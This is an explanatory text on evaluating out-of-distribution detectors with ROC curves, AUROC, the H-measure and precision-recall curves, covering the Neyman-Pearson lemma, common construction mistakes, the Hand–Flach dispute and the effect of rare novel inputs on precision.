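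A detector can reach the hull by choosing randomly between two thresholds. At a false alarm rate of 25%, the original curve has a detection rate of 75%. Using a coin toss to choose between thresholds of 0.6 and 0.38 for each input gives the same false alarm rate on average, but a detection rate of 87.5%.

The other repair is to treat scores of 0.40 and 0.50 as equally suspicious. Gneiting and Vogel describe the *pool adjacent violators* algorithm, which replaces each score with the share of inputs at that score that are novel. It merges neighbouring scores wherever this share would fall as the score rises. In the example, all scores up to 0.35 become 0, the scores 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70 become ½, and the two highest become 1. The ROC curve of the new scores is the convex hull of the original curve.

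Curves drawn from real data almost always have dents. Sacchetto and Gasparini (2018), in *Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems*, complain that everybody writes that ROC curves should be concave but everybody uses ones that are not. Most small dents are due to chance. The one in the example depends on two inputs, and another sample might not have it. A repair should therefore use one set of data to choose which scores to merge and another to draw the new curve. Otherwise, the repair will partly fit the noise.

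A large dent in a curve from thousands of inputs needs an explanation, and one common cause is unequal spread. *Proper ROC models*, another chapter of the same textbook, examines a case that corresponds to familiar scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and novel scores with mean 1.4 and standard deviation 2. The area is 0.73, but the curve is below the diagonal at false alarm rates between 92% and 100%. Because the novel scores are so spread out, very low scores are also more common among novel inputs than among familiar ones. The likelihood ratio is lowest at a score of about −0.47 and rises in both directions. Flagging the scores farthest from −0.47 on either side gives a curve with no dent and an area of 0.78.

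### The best possible curve

The *Neyman-Pearson lemma* extends this idea from the score to the input itself. Let *p*<sub>novel</sub>(*x*) and *p*<sub>familiar</sub>(*x*) be the probability densities of an input *x* in the two groups. The lemma states that no detector with the same false alarm rate, or a lower one, can have a higher detection rate than a detector that raises an alarm when

$$\frac{p_{\text{novel}}(x)}{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)}>t$$

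If many inputs have a ratio of exactly *t*, the detector may have to flag some of them at random to reach a given false alarm rate.

The proof compares the likelihood-ratio detector with any other detector that has the same false alarm rate. The other detector does not flag some set *A* of the inputs that the likelihood-ratio detector flags, and flags another set *B* instead. The two sets must contain the same share *q* of familiar inputs, or the false alarm rates would differ. Every input in *A* has a ratio above *t*, so *A* contains at least a share *t* × *q* of the novel inputs. Every input in *B* has a ratio of at most *t*, so *B* contains at most that share. Flagging *B* instead of *A* therefore cannot raise the detection rate. Because this holds at every false alarm rate, the likelihood ratio has the highest possible ROC curve and the largest possible area under it.

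Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) apply the lemma to out-of-distribution detection in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. They note that AUROC and the false alarm rate at 5% misses depend on a score only through its ROC curve, so the likelihood ratio is optimal for both. So is any strictly increasing function of it, such as the probability that *x* is novel, whatever the prevalence of novel inputs. An ideal classifier trained to tell familiar inputs from novel ones would therefore have the optimal curve.

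The optimal score depends on *p*<sub>novel</sub>, which is unknown, so a score that is optimal against house numbers may not be optimal against random noise. Some detectors estimate only *p*<sub>familiar</sub> and flag inputs where it is low. That rule is optimal if *p*<sub>novel</sub> is the same everywhere, which is a strong assumption about novel inputs. As Paplhám and colleagues stress, the ratio depends only on how common an input is in each group, not on whether the classifier that the detector is supposed to protect gets it wrong.

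Medlock and Oppenheim (2020), in *Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests*, prove that if thresholds on a score give a concave ROC curve, that curve is optimal in the Neyman-Pearson sense among rules that use only that score. A detector with a concave curve may still be worse than one that uses a different score. For example, a purely random score gives a diagonal line, which is concave, and no rule using only that score can do better, but a different score might separate the groups perfectly.

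### Mistakes in construction

Several common mistakes produce a believable curve and no error message. Applied to the worked example, whose correct area is 0.896, they have these effects:

| Mistake | Area | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed sign | 0.104 | Curve below the diagonal |
| Scores capped at 0.70 | 0.854 | Long straight line from (0, 0) |
| Alarms at a threshold of 0.6 used in place of scores | 0.792 | One corner and two straight lines |
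| Training inputs used as the familiar group, scoring 0.15 lower | 0.958 | None |
| Each group rescaled separately to run from 0 to 1 | 0.625 | Sloping first and last steps |

Sign errors are easy to make because many published scores, including ODIN's, are higher for familiar inputs. Printing each group's average score next to the area under the curve catches most of these errors. Swapping the positive class along with the sign leaves the area unchanged, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, but reflects the curve across the diagonal from the top left corner to the bottom right.

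Rounding and capping both create ties. The best-known case is the softmax function. When one logit exceeds the other nine by about 20, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the top probability to exactly 1. All such inputs then share the lowest anomaly score, −1, and the curve ends in a long straight line to (1, 1). The cure is to calculate an increasing function of the score that does not saturate, such as

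$$\log\sum_{j\neq k} e^{z_j-z_k}$$

where *k* is the class with the largest logit. Without the rounding, this has the same curve as the maximum softmax probability. Coarse scores usually lower the area. In Hanley and McNeil's example, a smooth curve fitted to the five-point ratings had an area of 0.911, compared with 0.893 for the straight-line version. The extreme case is to give the software yes-or-no alarms instead of scores, which leaves a single point between the corners. *Empirical AUC* recommends always plotting the points, because the calculation returns an area even when most of it lies under one long line.

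Scoring training data is harder to notice because it makes the curve look better. A network is usually more confident about images it was trained on, and a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training image will give those images a score of zero. Hendrycks and Gimpel took their familiar inputs from the test set for each task. A second ROC curve can check for the problem, with training inputs as the familiar group and held-out familiar inputs in place of the novel ones. Both groups come from the same distribution, so the area under this curve should be close to 0.5. If it is well above that, the scores partly reflect whether an image was in the training set.

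Normalising each group's scores separately distorts the ROC curve, because the curve measures the difference between the groups. If a tester subtracts each group's own mean and divides by its own standard deviation, two bell curves of equal spread will coincide, and the area will be 0.5 however large *d*′ was. Rescaling is harmless only if the same increasing function is applied to every score. The mistake can also happen inside the network. Batch normalisation, a layer in many image classifiers, rescales each batch of inputs by that batch's own mean and spread when it is in training mode. If the tester leaves that mode on and runs familiar and novel inputs in separate batches, an input's score will depend on which group it was run with. The tester can detect this by scoring a few inputs again, one at a time in evaluation mode, and checking whether their scores change.

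## What the area under the curve says and leaves out

AUROC has two exact meanings, and neither depends on the threshold that a user will set. An AUROC of 0.95 does not mean that a detector is right about 95% of inputs.

An area under the curve of 0.95 means that a random novel input outscores a random familiar one 95% of the time. The area therefore measures how well the score ranks inputs. In use, as Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) point out in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, inputs seldom arrive in pairs with one known to be novel. A detector must instead judge each input alone, against a fixed threshold.

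The area under the curve also equals the curve's average height, because the graph is one unit wide. An AUROC of 0.95 therefore means that the detection rate averages 95% when every false alarm rate from 0 to 100% counts equally. Half the weight in this average falls on thresholds that flag more than half of all familiar inputs, and almost any detector would be useless at such thresholds. A user who can tolerate at most 5% false alarms needs only the leftmost twentieth of the graph. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, thought it improbable that equal weighting would suit any real problem.

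The area puts only a weak limit on the errors in that twentieth. Suppose the detection rate is *y* at a false alarm rate of *x*. The curve never falls, so it is no higher than *y* to the left of *x*, and it cannot exceed 1 to the right. The area is then at most *xy* + (1 − *x*), which rearranges to

$$\text{miss rate at } x \;\le\; \frac{1-\text{AUROC}}{x}$$

An AUROC of 0.99 guarantees that the detector misses no more than 20% of novel inputs at 5% false alarms, but guarantees nothing at 1%. An AUROC of 0.95 guarantees nothing even at 5%, because a detector that catches no novel inputs until the false alarm rate reaches 5%, and all of them after that, has an AUROC of exactly 0.95.

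### From areas to error rates

Most curves are nowhere near that extreme, and the model with two equal bell curves gives a more typical translation from areas to detection rates:

| AUROC | Caught at 5% false alarms | Caught at 1% | Caught at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 32% | 13% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |
| 0.999 | 99.7% | 98% | 90% |

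The right-hand columns matter to services with a lot of traffic. A service that receives a million familiar inputs a day gets 50,000 false alarms at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and still gets 1,000 at 0.1%. At the 0.1% rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 misses more than three quarters of novel inputs.

Differences in area near the top of the scale are also larger than they look. At a 1% false-alarm rate, going from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts the miss rate from 50% to 17%, and going from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts it to 2%.

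### When real curves are worse than the model

Liang and colleagues' tests of their detector ODIN provide a check on these figures. The results date from 2017 and say little about current detectors, but they list both the area and the miss rate at 5% false alarms for each test. Liang and colleagues trained two kinds of image network, DenseNet and the Wide ResNet WRN-28-10, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. They tested each against five sets of novel photographs and two sets of random noise. For comparison with ODIN they also ran the maximum softmax probability, which gives 28 results for that simpler score. Some of them appear here beside the miss rate that the bell-curve model predicts from the area:

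| Network and familiar images | Novel images | AUROC | Predicted miss rate | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 95.3% | 23% | 34.7% |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 99.5% | 2% | 0.3% |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 72.2% | 79% | 79.2% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Uniform noise | 83.2% | 61% | 88.3% |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | Uniform noise | 84.1% | 59% | 98.2% |
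| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 84.3% | 59% | 99.2% |

The model sometimes predicts the miss rate correctly and occasionally overestimates it, but in 24 of the 28 results the detector missed more novel images than predicted. *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (Halligan, Altman and Mallett, 2015) found that the confidence scores of people reading CT scans of the colon were also far from normally distributed.

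The strangest result is in the last row, where a detector with an area of 84.3% does worse than chance at 5% false alarms. It detects only 0.8% of the noise images at that point, while a random score would detect 5%. The part of the curve to the left of that point adds at most 0.05 × 0.008 = 0.0004 to the area. To reach 0.843 in total, the detection rate must average about 89% over the rest of the graph. The curve therefore stays near zero up to a false alarm rate of 5%, then climbs steeply to near the top.

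This shape arises when the scores of the novel inputs cluster just below those of the most suspicious familiar ones. If all the noise images had exactly the same score, and 15.7% of the CIFAR-100 photographs scored as more novel, the curve would be flat up to 15.7% and then vertical, with an area of 84.3%. The real scores were surely less tidy, but something like this is plausible because noise images all look much alike, so a network may well be about equally confident on all of them. CIFAR-100 also contains many photographs that are hard for the network, which misclassified 19.9% of the test set. At a strict threshold, nearly all the alarms would then be for difficult photographs, and the detector would miss the noise.

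ODIN caught almost all of the same noise with the same network. It changes the maximum softmax probability in two ways. First, it divides every logit by a temperature constant *T* before applying the softmax. With *T* as high as 1,000, the exponential no longer exaggerates differences between logits, and the score depends almost entirely on how far the top logit is above the average logit. Second, ODIN alters each pixel very slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, then scores the altered image. Liang and colleagues observed that this tends to raise the score of familiar images more than that of novel ones.

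These changes lowered the miss rate on Gaussian noise from 99.2% to 1.0% and raised the area from 84.3% to 98.5%. On DenseNet with CIFAR-10 and cropped TinyImageNet photographs, the miss rate fell from 34.7% to 4.3%, while the area rose only from 95.3% to 99.1%. Someone who read only the areas would have thought the improvement modest, even though the number of misses fell by a factor of eight. The comparison favours ODIN somewhat, because Liang and colleagues tuned the temperature and the size of the alteration on 1,000 images from each novel dataset.

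### Crossing curves

In the table's two uniform-noise rows, the area and the miss rate rank the networks differently. WRN-28-10 has the larger area, 84.1% against 83.2%, but at 5% false alarms it catches 1.8% of the noise, while DenseNet catches 11.7%. DenseNet's curve is higher at that point but lower on average, so the two curves must cross.

Curves can cross and still have the same area. Imagine two detectors:

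- With detector A, 60% of novel inputs score above every familiar input. The other 40% are mixed evenly among the familiar ones.
- With detector B, no novel input stands out. All of them are mixed evenly among the highest-scoring 40% of familiar inputs.

A's curve starts at a detection rate of 60% and runs in a straight line to the top right corner. B's curve starts at a detection rate of zero, rises in a straight line to 100% at a false alarm rate of 40%, and stays there.

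| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Detection rate at 1% false alarms | 60.4% | 2.5% |
| Detection rate at 5% false alarms | 62% | 12.5% |
| Detection rate at 40% false alarms | 76% | 100% |
| False alarm rate at 5% misses | 87.5% | 38% |

The area under the curve does not show which detector suits a given use. A is better for a user who must keep false alarms rare. B is better if every miss is a disaster and a person can review 40% of ordinary inputs, because A cannot detect the last novel inputs without flagging nearly everything.

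Hand expected crossings to be common in practice, because researchers usually improve a classifier in small steps and so compare versions with similar curves. Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi's comparison of classifiers on ten datasets supports this, since a single classifier had the best curve throughout on only one of them. Van Calster and colleagues (2020) compared two medical risk models whose curves cross, using the threshold at which doctors would act, a predicted risk of 20%. The model with the larger area caught slightly more cases (97.0% against 96.7%) but gave false alarms for more healthy patients (80.9% against 73.6%), so the model with the smaller area was more useful at that threshold.

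### "Excellent" from 90%

Readers often use verbal grades to interpret the area under the curve. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggested in a footnote that 90% to 100% is excellent, 80% to 90% good, 70% to 80% fair, 60% to 70% poor and 50% to 60% a fail, but they called this interpretation "debatable, imprecise". These are the bands used for school marks. *The Area Under an ROC Curve*, a teaching page from the University of Nebraska Medical Center, takes its grades for medical tests from the "traditional academic point system".

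The labels "excellent" and "good" do not match the detectors' error rates. A detector at the bottom of the "excellent" band catches 57% of novel inputs at 5% false alarms and 30% at 1%, even if its scores follow the bell-curve model. The softmax score on DenseNet had an area of 95.3%, well inside that band, but missed more than a third of the TinyImageNet photographs. WRN-28-10's area of 84.3% on Gaussian noise counts as "good", although at 5% false alarms it detected less of the noise than flagging images at random would have.

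Writers also disagree about which words describe a given area. CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/roc* prints the school-mark scale next to one from Hosmer and Lemeshow's 2000 textbook, which calls 0.80 to 0.90 "excellent" and anything from 0.90 "outstanding". Both scales are still in use. *PRIME 2.0*, a 2025 checklist for AI in heart imaging, reserves "excellent" for areas above 0.90, while *Leveraging multigenerational health data to enhance mental disorder risk prediction*, also from 2025, uses it for 0.80 to 0.89.

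Grades can also tempt researchers to aim for the boundaries. In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) collected 306,888 areas from the abstracts of medical papers. They found too many values just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and too few just below, whereas a histogram of the values should be smooth if nobody is aiming at a target. The pattern remained when they kept only the highest value from each abstract. They attribute it to researchers who re-analyse their data until the area passes a boundary, or who report only the best of many models. They also found no scientific basis for the boundaries. Their evidence comes from medicine, but anyone testing a detector could use the methods they list, such as choosing the best random seed or the most convenient dataset.

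### Hand's objection

Crossing curves had been a familiar problem for years when Hand raised a deeper one in 2009. Hand argued that the AUROC measures different classifiers by different standards, even when their curves do not cross.

The argument starts from costs. Let a false alarm cost *c* and a miss cost 1 − *c*, so that *c* = 0.5 means that both are equally bad. If π<sub>f</sub> and π<sub>n</sub> are the shares of familiar and novel inputs in use, the average loss per input is

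$$\text{loss}=c\,\pi_f\times\text{false alarm rate}+(1-c)\,\pi_n\times\text{miss rate}$$

Suppose a false alarm has a loss of *c* and a miss has a loss of 1 − *c*. If an input with a certain score has a probability *p* of being novel, flagging it has an expected loss of *c*(1 − *p*), and letting it pass has an expected loss of (1 − *c*)*p*. Flagging has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is above *c*, so the best threshold depends on *c*.

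Testers seldom know *c* in advance. They can instead decide how likely each value is, work out the loss at the best threshold for each, and average the losses using those likelihoods as weights. Call the result *L*. Hand showed that one particular set of weights turns this average into the AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC}=1-\frac{L}{2\,\pi_f\,\pi_n}$$

Under these weights, a value of *c* counts in proportion to how often the detector assigns an input a probability *p* = *c* of being novel. The weights therefore depend on the detector, which can lead to absurd results. Suppose half of all inputs are novel. Detector A puts 70% of inputs into its mixed group, where the probability of being novel is 0.29. Its AUROC therefore gives a weight of 70% to *c* = 0.29, which makes a miss two and a half times as bad as a false alarm. Detector B also puts 70% of inputs into its mixed group, but the probability there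 is 0.71, so its AUROC gives a weight of 70% to *c* = 0.71, which makes a false alarm two and a half times as bad as a miss.

How bad a miss is compared with a false alarm depends on the detector's job, not on which detector is used. Hand compared using the AUROC to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then calling the person with the larger number taller.

### The H-measure

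Hand's remedy was to use the same weights for every classifier. The resulting H-measure is

$$H=1-\frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

where *L*<sub>max</sub> is the loss of a classifier whose scores do not separate the groups at all. *H* is the fraction of that loss that the classifier avoids, from 0 for a useless one to 1 for a perfect one. Ideally the tester chooses weights that reflect the application. As a default, Hand proposed the Beta(2,2) distribution, which gives *c* a weight of 6*c*(1 − *c*). This is greatest when the two errors are equally costly and falls to zero when one of them costs nothing.

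*H* and AUROC can rank classifiers differently. On a small set of bank customers, Hand compared two ways of predicting who would turn out to be a good customer. The second had the larger AUROC, 0.591 against 0.567, but the smaller *H*, 0.035 against 0.038. Both were close to useless and the differences are slight, so the example doesn't show that the change in ranking matters much.

The default also can't always separate two detectors. If half of all inputs are novel, detectors A and B both have an *H* of 0.45, because their curves are mirror images and the default treats the two errors alike. Choosing between them requires a judgment about how bad each error is. Hand suggested the Beta(4,2) distribution for cases where we know which kind of error is probably worse. If that error is false alarms, the distribution gives A an *H* of 0.55 and B 0.32.

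In *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012), Hand and Anagnostopoulos proposed new default weights for problems where one class is much rarer than the other. These weights peak where *c* equals the share of the rarer class. If 1% of inputs are novel, the most weight goes to the case where a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Hand and Anagnostopoulos reasoned that if novel inputs were rare and missing one did little harm, a user would lose very little by missing them all. The change makes *H* depend even more on prevalence, which for novel inputs is often a guess.

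### The reply, and what remained in dispute

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accepted Hand's algebra but rejected his assumption that the user always picks the best threshold for the costs. They considered this too optimistic, since many users know nothing about ROC curves, and the best threshold on one set of data may not be the best on the next.

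They considered a user who picks a test input at random and takes its score as the threshold, without regard to costs. They let every value of *c* be equally likely. If familiar and novel inputs are equally common, and costs are scaled so that the loss equals the error rate when both errors are equally bad, the expected loss is

$$\frac{1-\text{AUROC}}{2}+\frac{1}{4}$$

The imaginary user chooses the threshold by the same rule for every detector, so the AUROC is a consistent measure. But the rule is careless, and by this formula even a perfect detector has a loss of 1/4. If the threshold is the score of a novel input, about half of the other novel inputs score lower and go unflagged, although a threshold between the scores of the familiar and novel inputs would have flagged them all.

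Flach and colleagues also criticized the H-measure. They showed that it is a variant of an existing measure, the area under Drummond and Holte's cost curve, which plots the lowest achievable loss against the relative weight of the two errors. The area under the cost curve counts all weights equally, while the H-measure weights them by a Beta(2,2) distribution. Hand had admitted that this distribution was an arbitrary choice, and Flach and colleagues saw no reason to prefer it to equal weighting.

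Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) answered that the AUROC is either inconsistent or unsuitable. They agreed that it is consistent in screening, where a clinic can examine only a certain share of people and sets the threshold to match. But the AUROC then treats every share as equally likely, from almost nobody to almost everybody. In 2021 they granted that Flach and colleagues' derivation was correct but repeated the objection, using the example of stoneman syndrome, which affects about one person in two million. No clinic looking for it would want to flag 90% of the population. They also asked why anyone who ignores how serious each kind of error is when setting the threshold would choose it at random, when a single threshold could minimise the expected loss.

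By then the mathematics was no longer in dispute. *A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012) had shown that several common measures, including AUROC, each give the expected loss for a different way of choosing thresholds. The remaining question is which of these ways is closest to how the detector will be used. Hand had recognised that a tester must fix either the weights on costs or the weights on false alarm rates, because fixing one set makes the other vary between classifiers. He fixed the weights on costs, arguing that costs belong to the problem while the user chooses the false alarm rate.

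For out-of-distribution detection, there is a good case for setting the threshold by false alarm rate. Users rarely know how common novel inputs will be or what they will look like, so they cannot calculate the probability that an input is novel. But they have plenty of familiar inputs and can set a threshold that flags a chosen share of them, as Liang and colleagues did when they let 95% of familiar images pass. With thresholds set this way, an average over false alarm rates applies the same weights to every detector, which answers most of the objection that the measure is inconsistent. The objection that it is unsuitable remains strong, because an even average gives a false alarm rate of 90% as much weight as one of 1%.

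### What the area is good for

Neither side objected to the AUROC as a measure of ranking. Flach and colleagues called that reading "undoubtedly model-independent and therefore coherent", and Hand and Anagnostopoulos accepted the area as a valid measure of how well a score separates two classes. Researchers need such a measure to compare scoring formulas before anyone knows where the detector will run, how many false alarms its users can handle or how serious a miss would be. Two researchers with the same scores will also get the same AUROC.

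Comparing detectors by area is safest when one curve lies above the other everywhere. The detector with the larger area is then at least as good at every false alarm rate, however much false alarms and missed detections matter. If the curves cross, the detector with the larger area is better only on average, and the choice depends on the range of false alarm rates at which the detector will be used. A tester can average over that range alone, but has to decide first where it begins and ends. If the tester has settled on a single false alarm rate, they can simply compare the detection rates there.

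## How often an alarm is right when novel inputs are rare

Someone who has to act on a detector's alarms needs to know its *precision*, the share of alarms raised by novel inputs. The ROC curve does not show precision, because each axis is a rate within one group, either novel or familiar inputs, and so does not depend on prevalence. If the number of familiar inputs doubles and the number of novel inputs stays the same, false alarms double and precision falls, but the curve does not change.

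### From the two rates to precision

Let π be the prevalence of novel inputs, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false alarm rate. Among all inputs, a share π*D* are novel and set off an alarm, and a share (1 − π)*F* are familiar and set off an alarm. By Bayes' rule, the precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi D}{\pi D+(1-\pi)F}$$

Suppose a detector receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are novel. It catches 95% of novel inputs and flags 5% of familiar ones, as a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 would in the model with two equal bell curves. It raises 95 correct alarms, along with 4,995 false alarms from the 99,900 familiar inputs. The precision is 95/5,090, or 1.9%, so a person checking the alarms would go through about 53 false ones for every correct one.

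If 10,000 of the 100,000 inputs were novel, the same detector at the same threshold would raise 9,500 correct alarms and 4,500 false ones. Its precision would be 68%, and it would miss 500 novel inputs.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, because the odds that an alarm is correct equal the odds that an input is novel multiplied by *D*/*F*. *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* (Kallner, 2017) explains this form for medical tests, where *D*/*F* is the positive likelihood ratio and doctors commonly look for a value of at least 3. The detector in the example has a ratio of 19. At a prevalence of 0.1%, an alarm raises the odds that an input is novel from 1 to 999 to 19 to 999. The alarm is still usually wrong, but it is informative and may be worth having if a second check takes little effort.

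For half the alarms to be right at this prevalence, *D*/*F* must be 999. At a detection rate of 95%, that means a false alarm rate of 0.095%, about a fiftieth of the earlier rate. In the bell-curve model, this requires an AUROC of 0.9996. Raising the original detector's threshold can also make half the alarms right. In the model, this happens when the false alarm rate falls to 0.05%, but the detector then catches only 50 of the 100 novel inputs.

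The table shows the precision at a detection rate of 95%:

| Prevalence | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 8.7% | 49% |

When a detector catches nearly all novel inputs, about half its alarms are right if its false alarm rate equals the prevalence.

### The same arithmetic in security

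Precision also falls with prevalence in computer security, where attacks are rare. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text meant to override the instructions given to a language model. These detectors look for attacks rather than out-of-distribution inputs, but the formula for precision is the same. When attacks fell from 10% of inputs to 0.1%, one detector's precision fell from 0.893 to 0.070, and another's fell from 0.813 to 0.038.

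Shire and Kim calculated these precisions from the detectors' error rates instead of counting alarms in live traffic. Readers can check the first pair by hand. A precision of 0.893 means odds of 8.3 to 1, which at nine harmless inputs per attack implies a likelihood ratio of about 75. At 999 harmless inputs per attack, that ratio gives odds of 0.075, or a precision of 7.0%.

*A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) studies attacks that flood industrial networks with traffic. It tested the formula by resampling its test data to the target prevalence, and the calculated and counted values agreed to within 0.1 percentage points. The paper also converts the false alarm rate into alarms per second for a test network that carried 340 traffic flows a second. One model's false alarm rate was 0.56% on one dataset, which gives about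 1.9 false alarms a second, or 165,000 a day, if nearly all traffic is harmless.

Alarms are right more often when the detector is better or when it runs where its targets are more common. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests limiting fraud checks to high-value decisions, which can raise the effective prevalence. In its hypothetical example, a defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of honest interactions. Its precision is 0.9% when one interaction in 10,000 is an attack, and 8.3% when one in 1,000 is. Since users rarely know the exact prevalence, the paper recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible prevalences.

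### The precision-recall curve

A *precision-recall curve* plots precision against the detection rate (called recall in this literature) at every threshold. It uses the same counts as the ROC curve. Davis and Goadrich (2006) proved in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* that, on a given dataset, each point on one curve corresponds to exactly one point on the other, except where the detection rate is zero. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) summarizes the curve in one number.

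A common estimate of this area is the *average precision*, which is the mean of the precisions at each novel input. In the earlier example with six familiar and four novel inputs, the precisions from the highest score down are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/6, and their average is 0.854. Replacing each familiar input with 100 that have the same score lowers the last two precisions to 3/103 and 4/204, and the average to 0.512. The AUROC is 0.896 in both cases.

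The AUPR of a random score also falls as novel inputs become rarer. A random score flags the same share of novel and familiar inputs, so its precision equals the prevalence at every threshold, apart from sampling noise. Its AUPR therefore equals the prevalence too, which falls from 40% to 0.7% in the example. A perfect score has an AUPR of 1 at any prevalence.

Joining the points of a precision-recall curve with straight lines can badly inflate the area. Correct and false alarms can both increase steadily as the threshold falls from one point to the next, but precision does not change in a straight line. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 433 positive and 56,164 negative cases, where the only known point between the ends has a detection rate of 2% and a precision of 100%. Straight lines give an area of 0.50, but the correct area is 0.031. *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting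 and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* compared ten tools that more than 3,000 published studies had used. The tools ranked classifiers differently, and some produced areas that were too high. A reported AUPR should therefore come with the method of calculation.

### Reading a published AUPR

Unlike the AUROC, the AUPR depends on which class is positive, so Hendrycks and Gimpel reported it both ways and printed the chance level beside each value. Three of their tests show why this is necessary:

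| Familiar inputs | Novel inputs | AUROC | AUPR, novel positive (chance) | AUPR, familiar positive (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 97% (67%) | 89% (33%) |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 95% | 60% (11%) | 99% (89%) |
| Reuters news, six subjects | Reuters news, two other subjects | 92% | 56% (4.5%) | 100% (95%) |

On the Reuters stories, an AUPR of 56% is more than twelve times the chance level, although it looks poor beside an AUROC of 92%. The 100% in the last column is only five points above the 95% that a random score would get. Papers still differ on which class to count as positive. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), for example, counts familiar inputs as positive. The chance level can also be high when novel inputs are the positive class. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026),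 in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, describe a common test that treats one CIFAR-10 class as normal and the other nine as anomalies, so random guessing scores 0.90.

The first two rows of the table have the same AUROC, but their AUPRs for novel inputs differ by 37 points. In the bell-curve model, an AUROC of 95% would give an AUPR of about 97% in the first test, where 67% of inputs are novel, and about 78% in the second, where 11% are. Roughly half the gap therefore comes from the different shares of novel inputs, and the rest presumably comes from the shapes of the curves. Neither test's AUPR predicts the AUPR in use, where novel inputs may make up 0.1% of the total.

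The AUPR at another prevalence can be calculated from the detection and false alarm rates at each threshold, but not from the original AUPR alone. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, tested a simple classifier on 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative cases and used these rates to predict the precision-recall curve for one positive case to every 10 negative. The prediction agreed well with the curve from a test set of 500 positive and 5,000 negative cases. This method works only if the novel inputs in use are of the same kind as those in the test, and the familiar inputs are too.

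Recalculating precision also avoids the need for a test set with a realistic mix of familiar and novel inputs. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) points out that for a disease affecting one person in 10,000, such a set would need 10,000 labelled negative cases for every positive one. But the tester still needs enough familiar inputs to measure a low false alarm rate. Suppose a detector that catches 95% of novel inputs raises 10 false alarms on 10,000 familiar inputs. The 95% confidence interval for the expected number of false alarms runs from about 5 to 18. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the precision could be from 34% to 66%, even if the detection rate is exactly right.

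### The dispute over class imbalance

Many researchers prefer precision-recall curves when one class is rare. In an influential 2006 paper, Davis and Goadrich warned that ROC curves "can present an overly optimistic view" of performance on such data. On a cancer detection dataset, two algorithms had similar ROC curves that looked close to ideal, but their precision-recall curves showed that one was clearly better and both had much room to improve.

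The two areas can also favour different algorithms. Davis and Goadrich constructed two rankings of 20 positive and 2,000 negative cases. The first put over half the positives near the top and had an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPR of 0.514. The second had a larger AUROC, 0.875, but an AUPR of 0.038. They also proved that if one ROC curve is above another everywhere, the same is true of their precision-recall curves, so this kind of reversal can happen only if the ROC curves cross.

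Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made a similar case with simulations in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. One simulated classifier caught 500 of 1,000 positives at a false alarm rate of 16%. This meant 160 false alarms and a precision of about 75% with 1,000 negatives, and 1,600 false alarms and a precision of about 25% with 10,000 negatives. The ROC curve was the same in both cases. They also tested programs that search for microRNA genes, on data with 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates. The program with the largest AUROC, 0.886, had an AUPR of only 0.054. The program with the largest AUPR, 0.106, had an AUROC of 0.772.

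These results show that someone who reads only an ROC curve can overlook many false alarms. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) rejected the broader claim that AUPR is the better measure for comparing models whenever positives are rare. Their argument concerns how much the area under each curve rises when a detector corrects one mistake.

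Correcting an error near the top of a ranking can raise the average precision far more than correcting one further down. Say a detector ranks 100 novel and 99,900 familiar inputs from highest score to lowest, with a familiar input first and a novel one second. Swapping them raises the precision at that novel input from 1/2 to 1 and the average precision by 0.005. If the 50th novel input is in place 1,001, just behind a familiar one, swapping those two raises the precision there from 50/1,001 to 50/1,000 and the average precision by only 0.0000005, a ten-thousandth as much. The AUROC rises by the same amount both times, because each swap corrects one of almost ten million pairs of a novel and a familiar input.

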